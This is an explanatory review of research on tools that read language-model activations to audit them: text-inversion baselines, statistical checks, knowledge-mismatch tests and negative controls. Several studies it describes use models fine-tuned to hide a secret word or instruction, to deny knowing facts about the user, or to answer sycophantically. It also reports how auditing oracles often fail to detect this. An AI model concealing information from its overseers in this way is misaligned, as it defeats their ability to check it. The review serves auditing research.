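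Some of the fine-tuned explainer's mistakes suggest that it was working from the input text. When asked for the official currency in the New Zealand example, it named the fifty-cent coin, though it correctly answered "New Zealand dollar" when asked for the monetary unit. For a text about paella in the Balearic Islands, it gave the Balearic Islands as the country of origin. Both times, it repeated a phrase from the target's input when the right answer wasn't in the input. These are only two examples, and Li and colleagues chose them to illustrate other points.

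### Recovering the text first

The baseline shows that the input text would have been enough. But an explainer never sees that text, so the objection also depends on evidence that the explainer could recover it from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model, called an inverter, to reconstruct the input from Llama's layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. They then ran the inverter on the six kinds of fact, which it hadn't been trained on, and gave an ordinary Llama model the reconstructed text and the question, but not the activations.

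When the inverter received the activations of every token, it reproduced the input text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in words and short phrases. With only the last token's activation, the best inverter scored 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which kept the kind of event and the year but got the stadium wrong.

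The table compares Llama's answers from the recovered text with those of the two explainers. The LIT scores are for layer 15 only. Patchscopes has two scores, one averaged over layers 1 to 15 under its usual rule and one with the layer-15 activation patched into a single layer of the explainer.

| Fact asked for | All tokens: LIT | All tokens: recovered text | One token: Patchscopes, usual rule | One token: Patchscopes, one answer | One token: recovered text |
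|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Food's country | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Company | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With all the tokens, the recovered text works as well as the original, and both average 0.64. Any explainer that receives a whole layer of activations could therefore answer these questions by text inversion. Li and colleagues write that inversion always scores higher when both methods use layer 15, but by their own figures it scored 10 points lower than the fine-tuned explainer on positions and 7 points lower on sports.

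The single-activation results are weaker. Inversion beats Patchscopes in five of the six categories when Patchscopes gets only one answer, but under the usual rule, which gives Patchscopes 32 chances, inversion loses clearly on positions, sports and constellations. The inverter tends to garble names, and a model can't infer an athlete's sport from the wrong name. The experiment doesn't show whether Patchscopes extracted information about the athlete that the inverter missed or benefited from the extra chances.

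The choice of text-only model also matters. Li and colleagues tried a second version that they had fine-tuned on the text of the LatentQA questions. On sports, its accuracy from the recovered text was 0.39, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary chat model. A researcher who had tried only the fine-tuned version would have concluded that activations add more than 40 points. An explainer should have to beat the strongest text-only model available.

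A poor reconstruction can also mean that the inverter is poor. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an explainer that works by text inversion. An inverter reconstructs a text from the activation of its last token, without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. At first this scored 0.458 on Llama's activations, slightly below the 0.475 for LatentQA training. They then had the inverter write eight reconstructions of each training text and trained it to prefer the better ones. They judged reconstructions by whether a model could answer questions from them and whether names and numbers matched. After four rounds the score rose to 0.608, and to 0.624 with a smaller model as the inverter. An activation oracle scored 0.423.

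Their questions are about the source text, so a method designed only to restore that text has an advantage. But researchers have often tested LatentQA explainers and activation oracles with the same kind of question, so recovering the text helps there too. Zhao and colleagues' gains may be somewhat inflated, because the same model supplied the training rewards and judged the final answers, and the improved inverters often produced repetitive text. Even so, a single activation seems to hold more of the text than Li and colleagues' inverters could extract.

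Writing out the reconstruction also lets an auditor read it and see what the answer is based on. On summaries of patients' medical notes, the explainers trained to answer questions made up a patient name in 87 to 99 per cent of cases. Zhao and colleagues' method did so in 10 per cent, although it recovered the right name in only 3 per cent.

### Activation oracles on tasks where the text doesn't help

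About 600,000 of an activation oracle's roughly one million training examples involve predicting nearby words, so it should be good at text inversion. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released, mostly on the target model Qwen3-32B. In three of their tasks, recovering nearby text shouldn't help.

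In one test, the target received an arithmetic problem and had to answer immediately, and the oracle had to predict the number the target was about to output. The oracle answered "10" or "12" for nearly every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The target may not have computed the answers to the harder problems, but the oracle also failed on 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues add that the right number could have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but they didn't check this.

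Another task tested whether the oracle could detect sycophancy, here meaning that the target changes its answer to suit the user. It used moral dilemmas in which a hint about the user's preference reliably switched the target's answer from A to B. The target's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, then argued for B without mentioning the user. The oracle had to say whether the user had influenced the answer. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sycophantic case above a random honest one, was 0.60 at best, while guessing gives 0.5. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but it was tested on its own training data. It could also have learned to tell arguments for A from arguments for B, which would have been enough to separate the cases.

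In the third task, Jakkli and colleagues ran the target on complete puzzles and on versions with a fact missing. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in either version. For each phrase, they compared the oracle's answer when the puzzle was complete with its answer when the puzzle was incomplete. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing, and it correctly named the missing fact at most once. This suggests that the oracle based its answers almost entirely on the phrase itself.

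Jakkli and colleagues also asked oracles why a target was about to backtrack, meaning to stop and reconsider a step in its reasoning. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason for 230 of about 2,300 such moments. A language model that saw only the preceding text could explain more than half of those 230, leaving about 100 that it could not. They also edited the earlier reasoning so that the target would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens at the point of measurement the same. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, and each time it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

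Some results were positive. The oracle predicted the preceding words of a chain of thought with an F1 score of 0.45, against 0.20 for a model that saw only the tokens at the point of measurement. (F1 combines the share of predicted words that were right with the share of the right words that were found.) The activations clearly helped here, but the task was text inversion. A better example comes from Jakkli and colleagues, who added a weak "pirate" vector to the target's activations. The target's reply looked almost unchanged, and a model that read it detected nothing, while the oracle described thoughts of the sea and a mood for adventure. The oracle must have got this from the activations, though the researchers had put the signal there.

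They also ran the oracle with no activations, which shows what it can do with the question alone. They asked it whether the target was hiding information about three topics that the Chinese government censors. It detected censorship in 7 of 9 attempts without activations and in 5 of 9 with them. Nine attempts are too few to show that activations make the oracle worse, but the results give no sign that activations help. The conference abstract, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that every evaluation of oracles include such a run, as well as tasks that control for text inversion.

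### Better oracles and a benchmark for them

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems through training. Nanda and Karvonen are co-authors, so the paper is more an attempt by some of the same people to improve activation oracles than a rebuttal.

Their most effective change was to replace the LatentQA questions, which they think encouraged guessing and vague answers. In the new dataset, another language model reads a target's chain of thought, splits it in two and writes a question about the second part. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations might answer it. They also replaced ordinary web text with the target's own output ("on-policy" data). They reasoned that predicting the next words of a web page depends mostly on the page, while predicting the target's own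 next words depends on what the target is doing. Finally, they supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which they add activations to the oracle.

AObench is a set of eleven tasks built to measure this effect. It includes versions of Jakkli and colleagues' tests for sycophancy, missing information, backtracking and arithmetic, and it scores oracles' answers on how specific they are and how often they contain fabricated claims. In one task, the oracle receives activations from identical tokens preceded by different text, and has to give different answers.

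On a scale where guessing scores 0, the original training recipe scored 0.244 and the full new one scored 0.435. The new questions alone brought the score to 0.310, and on-policy text alone brought it to 0.274. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The score for avoiding hallucination fell at first, then rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. Bauer and colleagues attribute the initial fall to the oracle making more specific claims that could turn out wrong. It is unclear whether the extra layers help. Bauer and colleagues report a gain of about 0.05 in the full paper, but in the conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* they call the results with several layers negative, with no substantial improvement.

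Bauer and colleagues call their gains in capability marginal. The new oracles still hallucinate frequently, and in many settings an auditor could learn the same thing by reading the target's chain of thought. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched simple probes but never clearly beat them.

They also argue that the original oracle was better at detecting sycophancy than it had seemed. Its accuracy was 0.50 because it answered "No" to almost everything, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, and an AUC based on those probabilities was 0.83. This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC. They may have calculated theirs from the yes-or-no answers, which would have hidden this signal. Since the activations came from a chain of thought, the 0.83 still needs to be compared with a text-only score.

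Bauer and colleagues make that comparison for backtracking. The original oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received the activation of one token. They scored 2.10 when it received activations from the last 50 tokens, slightly better than a copy of the target, Qwen3-8B, that answered from the full text. But the oracle had been trained extensively to answer such questions and the copy hadn't, so a fairer baseline would be a model that receives the text and the same training. Bauer and colleagues mention in a footnote that they tried this early on and found similar performance, though they don't trust the result enough to offer it as strong evidence. Repeating the experiment properly would be very useful, because it could show that much of the oracle's advantage comes from its training on the questions.

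### Checking whether activations add anything

If an explainer gets 72 of 100 questions right and the text-only baseline gets 60, researchers also need to know whether that gap is larger than chance would produce. Because the explainer and the baseline answer the same questions, researchers can use McNemar's test, as Li and colleagues do.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer right | 55 | 17 |
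| Explainer wrong | 5 | 23 |

The explainer and the baseline were both right or both wrong on 78 questions, so those questions don't favour either. Of the other 22, only the explainer was right on 17 and only the baseline was right on 5. If the activations added nothing, either method would be equally likely to be the one that was right on each of these 22 questions, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5, in either direction, would be 0.017. By the usual standard of 0.05, the activations (or something else that differs between the two methods) made a difference.

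The totals alone wouldn't have shown whether the explainer's lead was luck. Suppose the scores were still 72 and 60, but the explainer had correctly answered 32 questions that the baseline missed, and the baseline 20 that the explainer missed. The probability would then be about 0.13, and the same 12-point lead could easily be luck.

Testing several kinds of fact also makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Li and colleagues apply, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.008, so a p-value of 0.017 is no longer significant.

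Small tests can establish little. When Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle a choice of four reasons for each backtrack, it was right 66 per cent of the time and a text-only model 47 per cent. The test had 15 questions, so the scores correspond to 10 and 7 right answers. Even if the oracle also answered correctly every question the text-only model got right, two equally accurate models would split the remaining three disagreements 3–0, in one direction or the other, with probability 0.25.

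Li and colleagues report a significant difference between the fine-tuned explainer and the baseline on food, but this result is open to doubt. The scores, 0.45 and 0.58, differ by about 5 of the 36 questions. With one result per question, a difference that small can't give a p-value below 0.06. They probably pooled the results from all 15 layers, which would count each question 15 times and make the evidence look stronger than it is.

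### What a tie with the baseline means

Despite the tie, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned explainer must have used Llama's activations, since the text reached it in no other way. The tie doesn't show whether the explainer found the answer in the activations or found only the text and supplied the answer itself. In the New Zealand example, Llama may have added "dollar" to its activations as it read about the coin, and the explainer may have read it there. An explainer that did this every time would score about the same as one that always recovered the text and worked out the answer itself. The benchmark can't distinguish the two, so the tie is a reason to stop using the benchmark as evidence of access to the target's own knowledge.

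The text-only baseline is also less independent of the target than its name suggests. When it is a copy of the target, it computes practically the same activations from the same text, and it adds whatever the target adds from memory. It can therefore match a perfectly faithful explainer by repeating the computation that the explainer describes.

Beating the baseline is better evidence, but not proof, because the explainer may have scored higher only because it answers more briefly, had more chances or was trained on similar questions. To rule out text inversion, researchers need questions that the text can't answer, as with Karvonen and colleagues' secret words. For example, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLA explanations of the same prompt named different words when the target models had learned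 to conceal different words.

When an explainer ties with a text-only model, an auditor who only wants to know whether a model is about to backtrack can put the text into a chatbot and skip the explainer. Bauer and colleagues point out that an oracle that never beat a text-only model could still be useful, because it can show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, which a chatbot reading the transcript can't do.

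## Whose knowledge does the explanation report?

Even when the input text doesn't contain the answer to a question, the explainer may be able to answer from its own knowledge, which is the same as the target's if the explainer is a copy of the target. In a knowledge mismatch test, researchers give the two models different knowledge so that they can tell from the answer which model's knowledge it came from.

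### Invented people

Li and colleagues ran such a test with a dataset they call PersonaQA. They had language models invent 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. They fine-tuned the target on these texts but didn't show them to the explainer. The dataset has three versions:

- In the original, the facts suit the names. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
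- In the shuffled version, the same facts go to different people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and the facts are all made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The researchers ran the target on "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and gave the explainer the resulting activations and a question about one of the six facts. An explainer that reports the target's knowledge should do about equally well on every version, while one that relies on what the name suggests should do well only on the original. The table gives accuracy with Llama as both target and explainer.

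| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original | LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
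| Shuffled | LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On countries, the explainer fine-tuned with LIT fell from 0.72 to 0.03 to 0.00. On Ministral, it fell from 1.00 to 0.01 to 0.00.

A text-only baseline can also be very misleading. On the questions where Ministral scored perfectly, the baseline scored 0.03 because, according to Li and colleagues, the chat model mostly refused to answer or chatted past the 20-token limit. A researcher who compared only those two scores would have credited the activations with 97 points, although guessing from the name would have been enough to answer the questions.

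Li and colleagues then scored the explainer's answers about the target that had learned the shuffled facts against the original facts, which nobody had taught either model. Accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on countries and from 0.01 to 0.42 on board games. When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, the explainer still gave the country that his name suggests. Oddly, 0.94 is higher than the 0.72 for the target that had learned the original countries. Unless the runs differed in some other way, the target's training affected the explainer's answers without supplying the facts.

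They conclude that the explainer was relying on its own world knowledge. That is plausible, but the target had presumably also learned to associate the name with Pakistan before its fine-tuning, and a few hundred texts about one Frenchman may not have erased that association. "Pakistan" could therefore be an accurate reading of something in the target's activations. The shuffled test shows that the explainer didn't report the facts the target had just learned, but it can't show which model the association came from.

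The fantasy version removes this ambiguity, since neither model had any associations with Gravos Brixuna. But the explainer scores a point only if it produces "Zephyrball", a word it has never seen. An explainer that found in the activations that this person plays some invented ball game, and wrote that, would score zero.

### Teaching the explainer the facts

In a follow-up, Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question. They trained the target on all 200 people and fine-tuned the explainer on 160 of them before its LIT training. They then tested the explainer on the other 40.

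A reversed version of the test used an ordinary Llama that had never encountered the fantasy world as the target, and only the explainer had learned the facts. A faithful explainer should score 0 here, because the target's internals contain none of those facts.

| | Both know: Patchscopes | Both know: LIT | Both know: linear probe | Only explainer knows: Patchscopes | Only explainer knows: LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
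| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues infer that explainers may need to share the target's knowledge before they can describe it, and that explainers report their own knowledge when the target has none. How well the results support this depends on the score an explainer would get by guessing.

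If there are ten equally common answers, a guesser who knows the list of possible answers is right 10 per cent of the time. Guessing can reach 20 per cent if there are only five answers, or if one is much more common than the rest. Because the test has only 40 people, even a guesser with a true rate of 10 per cent would score 0.20 or higher on a given question about 4 per cent of the time. The LIT scores of 0.15 on sport and 0.20 on country are therefore weak evidence of anything beyond guessing, but the score of 0.33 on drinks is hard to get by luck unless the answers were very uneven.

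Patchscopes also gets its usual 32 attempts per question. If those attempts include five different answers from a list of ten, one of them will be right half the time. Guessing could therefore produce its highest score, 0.50 on board games, without any knowledge of the people.

The 40 test people were also new to the explainer. Its training had covered the fantasy world's vocabulary but not the facts about these people, so it couldn't have answered from memory. If it did beat guessing when both models had been trained on the fantasy world, the extra correct answers probably came from the target's activations. That would be evidence that the explainer can read those activations once it has learned the vocabulary, a more favourable conclusion than Li and colleagues draw.

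The reverse test supports the criticism better. Llama had never seen the word "Veloria", so when the explainer gives it as an answer about Llama's activations, the word must have come from the explainer. But this doesn't mean the explainer remembered the person. It had recalled 97 per cent of the favourite sports it had learned when asked in words before its LIT training, but it got 26 per cent in the reverse test. Much of the time it was probably picking a plausible item from the list.

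The scores in the two halves of the table are also similar. LIT averaged 0.24 when the target knew the facts and 0.27 when it didn't, and Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37. The comparison is imperfect because the reverse test used names that the explainer had learned, but an auditor couldn't tell from these scores which target had the knowledge.

### Were the facts in the activations?

An explainer hasn't failed if it misses a fact that isn't in the activations it receives. Li and colleagues checked that the first fantasy target had learned its facts by giving it sentences to complete, such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". The target's accuracy ranged from 0.50 on board games to 0.92 on music. But that sentence prompts the target to retrieve the country, while "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't particularly prompt it to retrieve a favourite drink, which could stay in the target's weights and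 never enter the activations.

Li and colleagues trained the linear probe in the table on the last token's activation for 160 people and tested it on the other 40, where it averaged 0.25. It scored 0.25 on sport, although the target recalled 97 per cent of the sports when asked. It scored 0.18 on country, but the target recalled only 20 per cent of the countries in this larger dataset, so there was little country knowledge to detect.

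The facts may have been mostly absent from that activation, or the probe may have been too poorly trained to find them, since it had about 16 examples of each answer to learn a pattern in vectors of 4,096 numbers. Nobody has established that the facts were there. The explainers' scores of zero on the first fantasy dataset therefore show that they didn't report the target's knowledge, but not whether they could have.

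Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows more about what the explainer itself contributes. The target had learned the shuffled facts. They took its activation for a person's name from one of the first ten layers and patched it into the same layer of the explainer, with a prompt asking for a description of the person. An ordinary Llama as the explainer got 2 or 3 per cent of the facts right. An explainer that had learned the same shuffled facts got 31 per cent right even from layer 1. The activation there should hold little besides the name, so most of those facts must have come from the explainer's own weights.

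Li and colleagues also found a small case of the opposite, where the information came from the target. The target, which had learned the shuffled facts, was given a description of a person that ended with "Their name is". The explainer had learned the original dataset, in which the same names went with different facts. Given activations from the target's last layers, the explainer produced part of the right name in up to 14 per cent of cases, but never the full name. It never produced even part of the name when the target hadn't learned the shuffled facts either. Li and colleagues point out that the target was already about to write the first name, and that the explainer's similar layers could simply have completed that prediction.

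### What activation oracles recover

The main reply to these results is that activation oracles do report things only the target has learned. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on fine-tuned copies with new knowledge that was absent from the oracle's training and, in most of the tasks, from the text.

| What the oracle has to find | Target | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word | Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 4%, best interpretability method |
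| A hidden instruction | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 52%, best interpretability method |
| The topic of harmful fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | about 2 out of 5 | about 2 out of 5, a method tuned for the task |
| Facts about invented people | three open models | about 14% | about 5%, untrained explainer |
| Facts about invented people | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | – |

The secret-word task best meets the conditions of a mismatch test. Each of 20 copies of Gemma has its own word, such as "gold" or "moon", which appears neither in the prompt nor in the texts the copy was fine-tuned on. The oracle already has these ordinary words in its vocabulary, but apart from the activations, it has no information about which word belongs to which copy. If it gave the same word every time, it would be right for at most one copy in 20, or 5 per cent. A score of 21 per cent is hard to explain unless the oracle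 gets some information from the activations.

The hidden instruction is a weaker test. The target receives the instruction in its prompt, encoded in base64 (a standard way of writing text as letters and digits), and follows it without revealing it. Many language models can decode base64, so an oracle that recovered this prompt from the activations might be able to read the instruction, although Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the models' secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. This is also the only task on which simpler methods did better. According to Anthropic's summary, prompting could get the target to reveal the secret.

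For the harmful fine-tuning, the researchers ran the original model and the fine-tuned copy on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. Subtraction removes much of the text's contribution, so this is a good control for text inversion. A score of 2 means that an auditing agent identified the topic, such as risky financial advice, from the oracle's description. Higher scores require noticing that something is wrong with the model. However, most of these copies behaved normally outside their topic, so there may have been nothing more to find.

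Another task was to identify which of two genders a model assumed its user to be. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, who also made the secret-word and hidden-instruction models, fine-tuned models to assume one gender and deny knowing it. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. An oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained only on the LatentQA data was right 91 per cent of the time with the best learning rate (how fast a model changes in training) and 65 per cent with the next best. A developer could therefore have reached very different conclusions about the same method depending on which learning rate they tried.

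Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people. Often only three to five people shared an answer, so an oracle that always named the same food would be right about 3 to 5 per cent of the time, close to the untrained explainer's score. The oracles scored well above that, at 14 per cent. It is unclear how high they could have scored, because the target models could answer most open questions about these people but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form.

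These results count against the idea that an explainer must already share the target's knowledge. But in every test, the target knew something the oracle didn't. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test the reverse case, so their results don't show how often an oracle substitutes its own knowledge. On the invented people, about 86 per cent of the open models' answers were wrong, and the oracles must have got those answers from something other than the facts the target had learned.

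One could check for such substitution with little effort by asking the oracle about the same name twice, once with activations from the fine-tuned target and once with activations from the original model. If the oracle answers "pizza" both times, its answer didn't depend on what the target learned in fine-tuning, even if the answer is right.

### Reading oneself and reading another model

Another way to separate the two models' knowledge is to change which model gives the explanation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe their own internal features and causal structure. They found that models explained themselves better than other models explained them, and concluded that models have privileged access to their own internals.

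Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the architecture would produce this advantage anyway. A model's layers already work with vectors in its own format, whereas a different model must first learn to translate them. A model could therefore have the advantage just because its own vectors are easier for it to read, without any special process for examining itself.

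A cross-model experiment by Li and colleagues shows how large the translation problem can be. It used PersonaQA's predecessor, which covers six kinds of fact, about currencies, athletes and so on. Ministral, trained with LIT to read Llama's activations, averaged 0.08, compared with 0.64 for a copy of Llama. When asked where paella comes from, it answered Japan. Ministral had answered 68 per cent of these questions correctly from the text, so it had the knowledge but couldn't use the activations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

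A fair comparison would need two explainers that decode the activations equally well. Researchers could first check that both recover the input text with the same accuracy, then ask about facts that only the target has learned. Until then, auditors face a trade-off, because a copy of the target decodes its activations best, but the copy's own knowledge is also the hardest to distinguish from the target's.

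Singh and colleagues apply similar scrutiny to models that report on themselves. For a report to count as introspection, they require that it depend on internal states in a way that the input can't account for, and that it come from a representation *of* those states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is unusually long could be accurate without meeting the second condition. An explanation written for an auditor doesn't have to meet the second condition, but it must depend on the target's internal states.

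Singh and colleagues found that some well-known evidence doesn't establish that a model has access to its own activations. In one experiment, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on the input embeddings, before any layer had run, and it matched or beat the model on labels taken from the activations' main direction of variation. For labels from a trained probe, they scrambled the probe's training data so that its output no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. This doesn't prove that the model has no access to its activations, because a model with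 access might also struggle to learn such an arbitrary label from examples.

In another experiment, Lindsey (2025) added a vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The model can't infer the answer from the input. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections at above-chance rates, often reported injections in these trials too. They still couldn't distinguish injections from manipulated prompts when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. Their reports are consistent with the models noticing only that something was unusual.

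The best-controlled positive result that Singh and colleagues discuss is a kind of mismatch test. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between flats, refrigerators and other things on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Random weights determined how much each person cared about five attributes, and the training examples showed only the choices. When asked, the models reported weights that correlated with those driving their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For the same models without fine-tuning, which had the general knowledge but not the weights, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. General knowledge of what people want therefore can't explain the result. The fine-tuned models were reporting their own knowledge, though they may have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences instead of observing a decision.

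### Questions on which models disagree

It can be hard to tell whose knowledge an explanation reports, because two models with separate knowledge can still give the same answers most of the time. Suppose an auditor asks an explainer whether the target will answer each of 100 questions correctly. The explainer ignores the target and reports whether it could answer each question itself. If the two models succeed and fail together on 80 questions, the explainer will be right about the target on those 80 and wrong on the other 20. The auditor can use those 20 to tell whose knowledge the explainer is reporting.

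In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with probes. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same questions and saved the activations at the end of each question, before the models answered. They then trained probes to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly, using either the target's own activations or another model's.

On the full test sets, the other models' activations predicted the target's success about as well as its own did for two of the three targets on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. Earlier studies had taken similar results as evidence that models have little or no privileged knowledge of whether they will be right. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones, so a probe on Gemma's activations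 could predict another model's success well by detecting whether Gemma itself knew the answer.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations were now better in all nine combinations of target and dataset, by about 5 per cent. On mathematics they still had no advantage. The factual advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which would fit with each model retrieving its own memories. Any model's activations may reflect how hard a calculation is, but whether a model remembers a particular fact depends on its training.

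Some of the 5 per cent gap may come from the other model's probe getting worse, rather than from useful information in the target's own activations. A probe that has learned to use Gemma's knowledge as a stand-in for Llama's will be misled on the questions where the two models disagree. This can only happen, though, if at least one model's activations contain a signal about its own knowledge. All the probes also did much worse on these questions than on the full sets, so the privileged signal is faint even where it exists.

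Li and colleagues propose a similar test for explainers. Researchers collect inputs that the target and the explainer answer differently, then check whether the explainer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. If the explainer is an exact copy of the target, no such inputs exist. Researchers would have to create disagreements by fine-tuning one of the models, or use models whose training data end at different dates.

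## False positives, answer bias and confidence

If an explainer answers "yes" every time an auditor asks whether a model is hiding something, it will appear to detect every secret in a test on 20 models with planted secrets. Researchers can only discover the problem by also testing models that have no secret, which are called negative controls. A "yes" on a negative control is a false positive, or false alarm.

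Open questions can produce false positives too, because an explainer that often gives the same word will be right whenever that word is the secret. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hide one of 20 words, subtracted the original model's activations from each copy's, and used an NLA to describe the difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, 40 per cent of the explanations for copies that hid some other word contained "book". The copy that hid "book" could therefore have scored about 40 per cent even if the NLA had found nothing in its activations. One of their measures counts a success if any of four explanations names the word. If each of the four independently had a 40 per cent chance of containing "book", at least one would contain it 87 per cent of the time.

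### What each negative control can rule out

Researchers have several kinds of negative control to choose from, and each tests for a different source of false positives.

- Activations from an unrelated prompt show whether the answer depends on what the target is processing. The auditor might ask about a secret while the target does arithmetic. This is a true negative only if the property comes and goes, because a model fine-tuned to keep a secret still has it while doing arithmetic.
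- Activations from a model without the property, run on the same prompt, show whether the text or the question is enough to produce a detection. Ideally this model has had as much fine-tuning as the target, on something harmless, since an explainer might otherwise react to any fine-tuning.
- Shuffled or random vectors work like the noise tests on EEG-to-text systems. Shuffling gives the explainer a real activation from the wrong item, while a random vector may be unlike anything in its training, so it may behave oddly for that reason alone.
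- Identical text read by different targets shows whether the answer depends on the target. If five targets have five different secrets, an explainer that uses only the text will give the same answer for all of them and be right at most 20 per cent of the time.

### Oracles that miss the word they trained on

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used several of these controls to study oracles trained on the suspect model itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on an ordinary model and then applied them to copies with secrets. An auditor might not have a version of the suspect model from before it acquired its secret, and would then have to train the oracle on the suspect model. This training might be expected to make the oracle especially good at reading that model.

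To test this, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Cooperative copies gave hints without naming the word, while strict copies refused attempts to extract it. Half of the copies were trained only on the word game, and the other half on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversation. This made 20 targets. All the oracles started from the original Qwen3-8B and were trained on the same questions, so they differed only in which model supplied the activations.

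The researchers then asked each oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" They gave it activations from the target's reply in one of five situations:

- The user asked for a hint.
- The user tried to extract the word, for example by posing as an administrator.
- The user told the target to think about the word without revealing it.
- The user asked for a hint, but the researchers supplied a neutral reply such as "I understand", which was the same for every target.
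- The user asked about something unrelated, such as 15 times 27.

Running 100 prompts three times each gave about 300 sets of activations for each target in each situation. With the fixed replies, the three runs of each prompt were identical, so only about 100 sets were distinct.

The table shows how often (%) oracles named the right word, averaged over the five words, for cooperative targets trained only on the game.

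| Situation | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracles trained on a copy with another word | Oracle trained on a copy with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Attempted extraction | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Thinking about the word | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Same text | 68 | 4 | 0 |
| Unrelated request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

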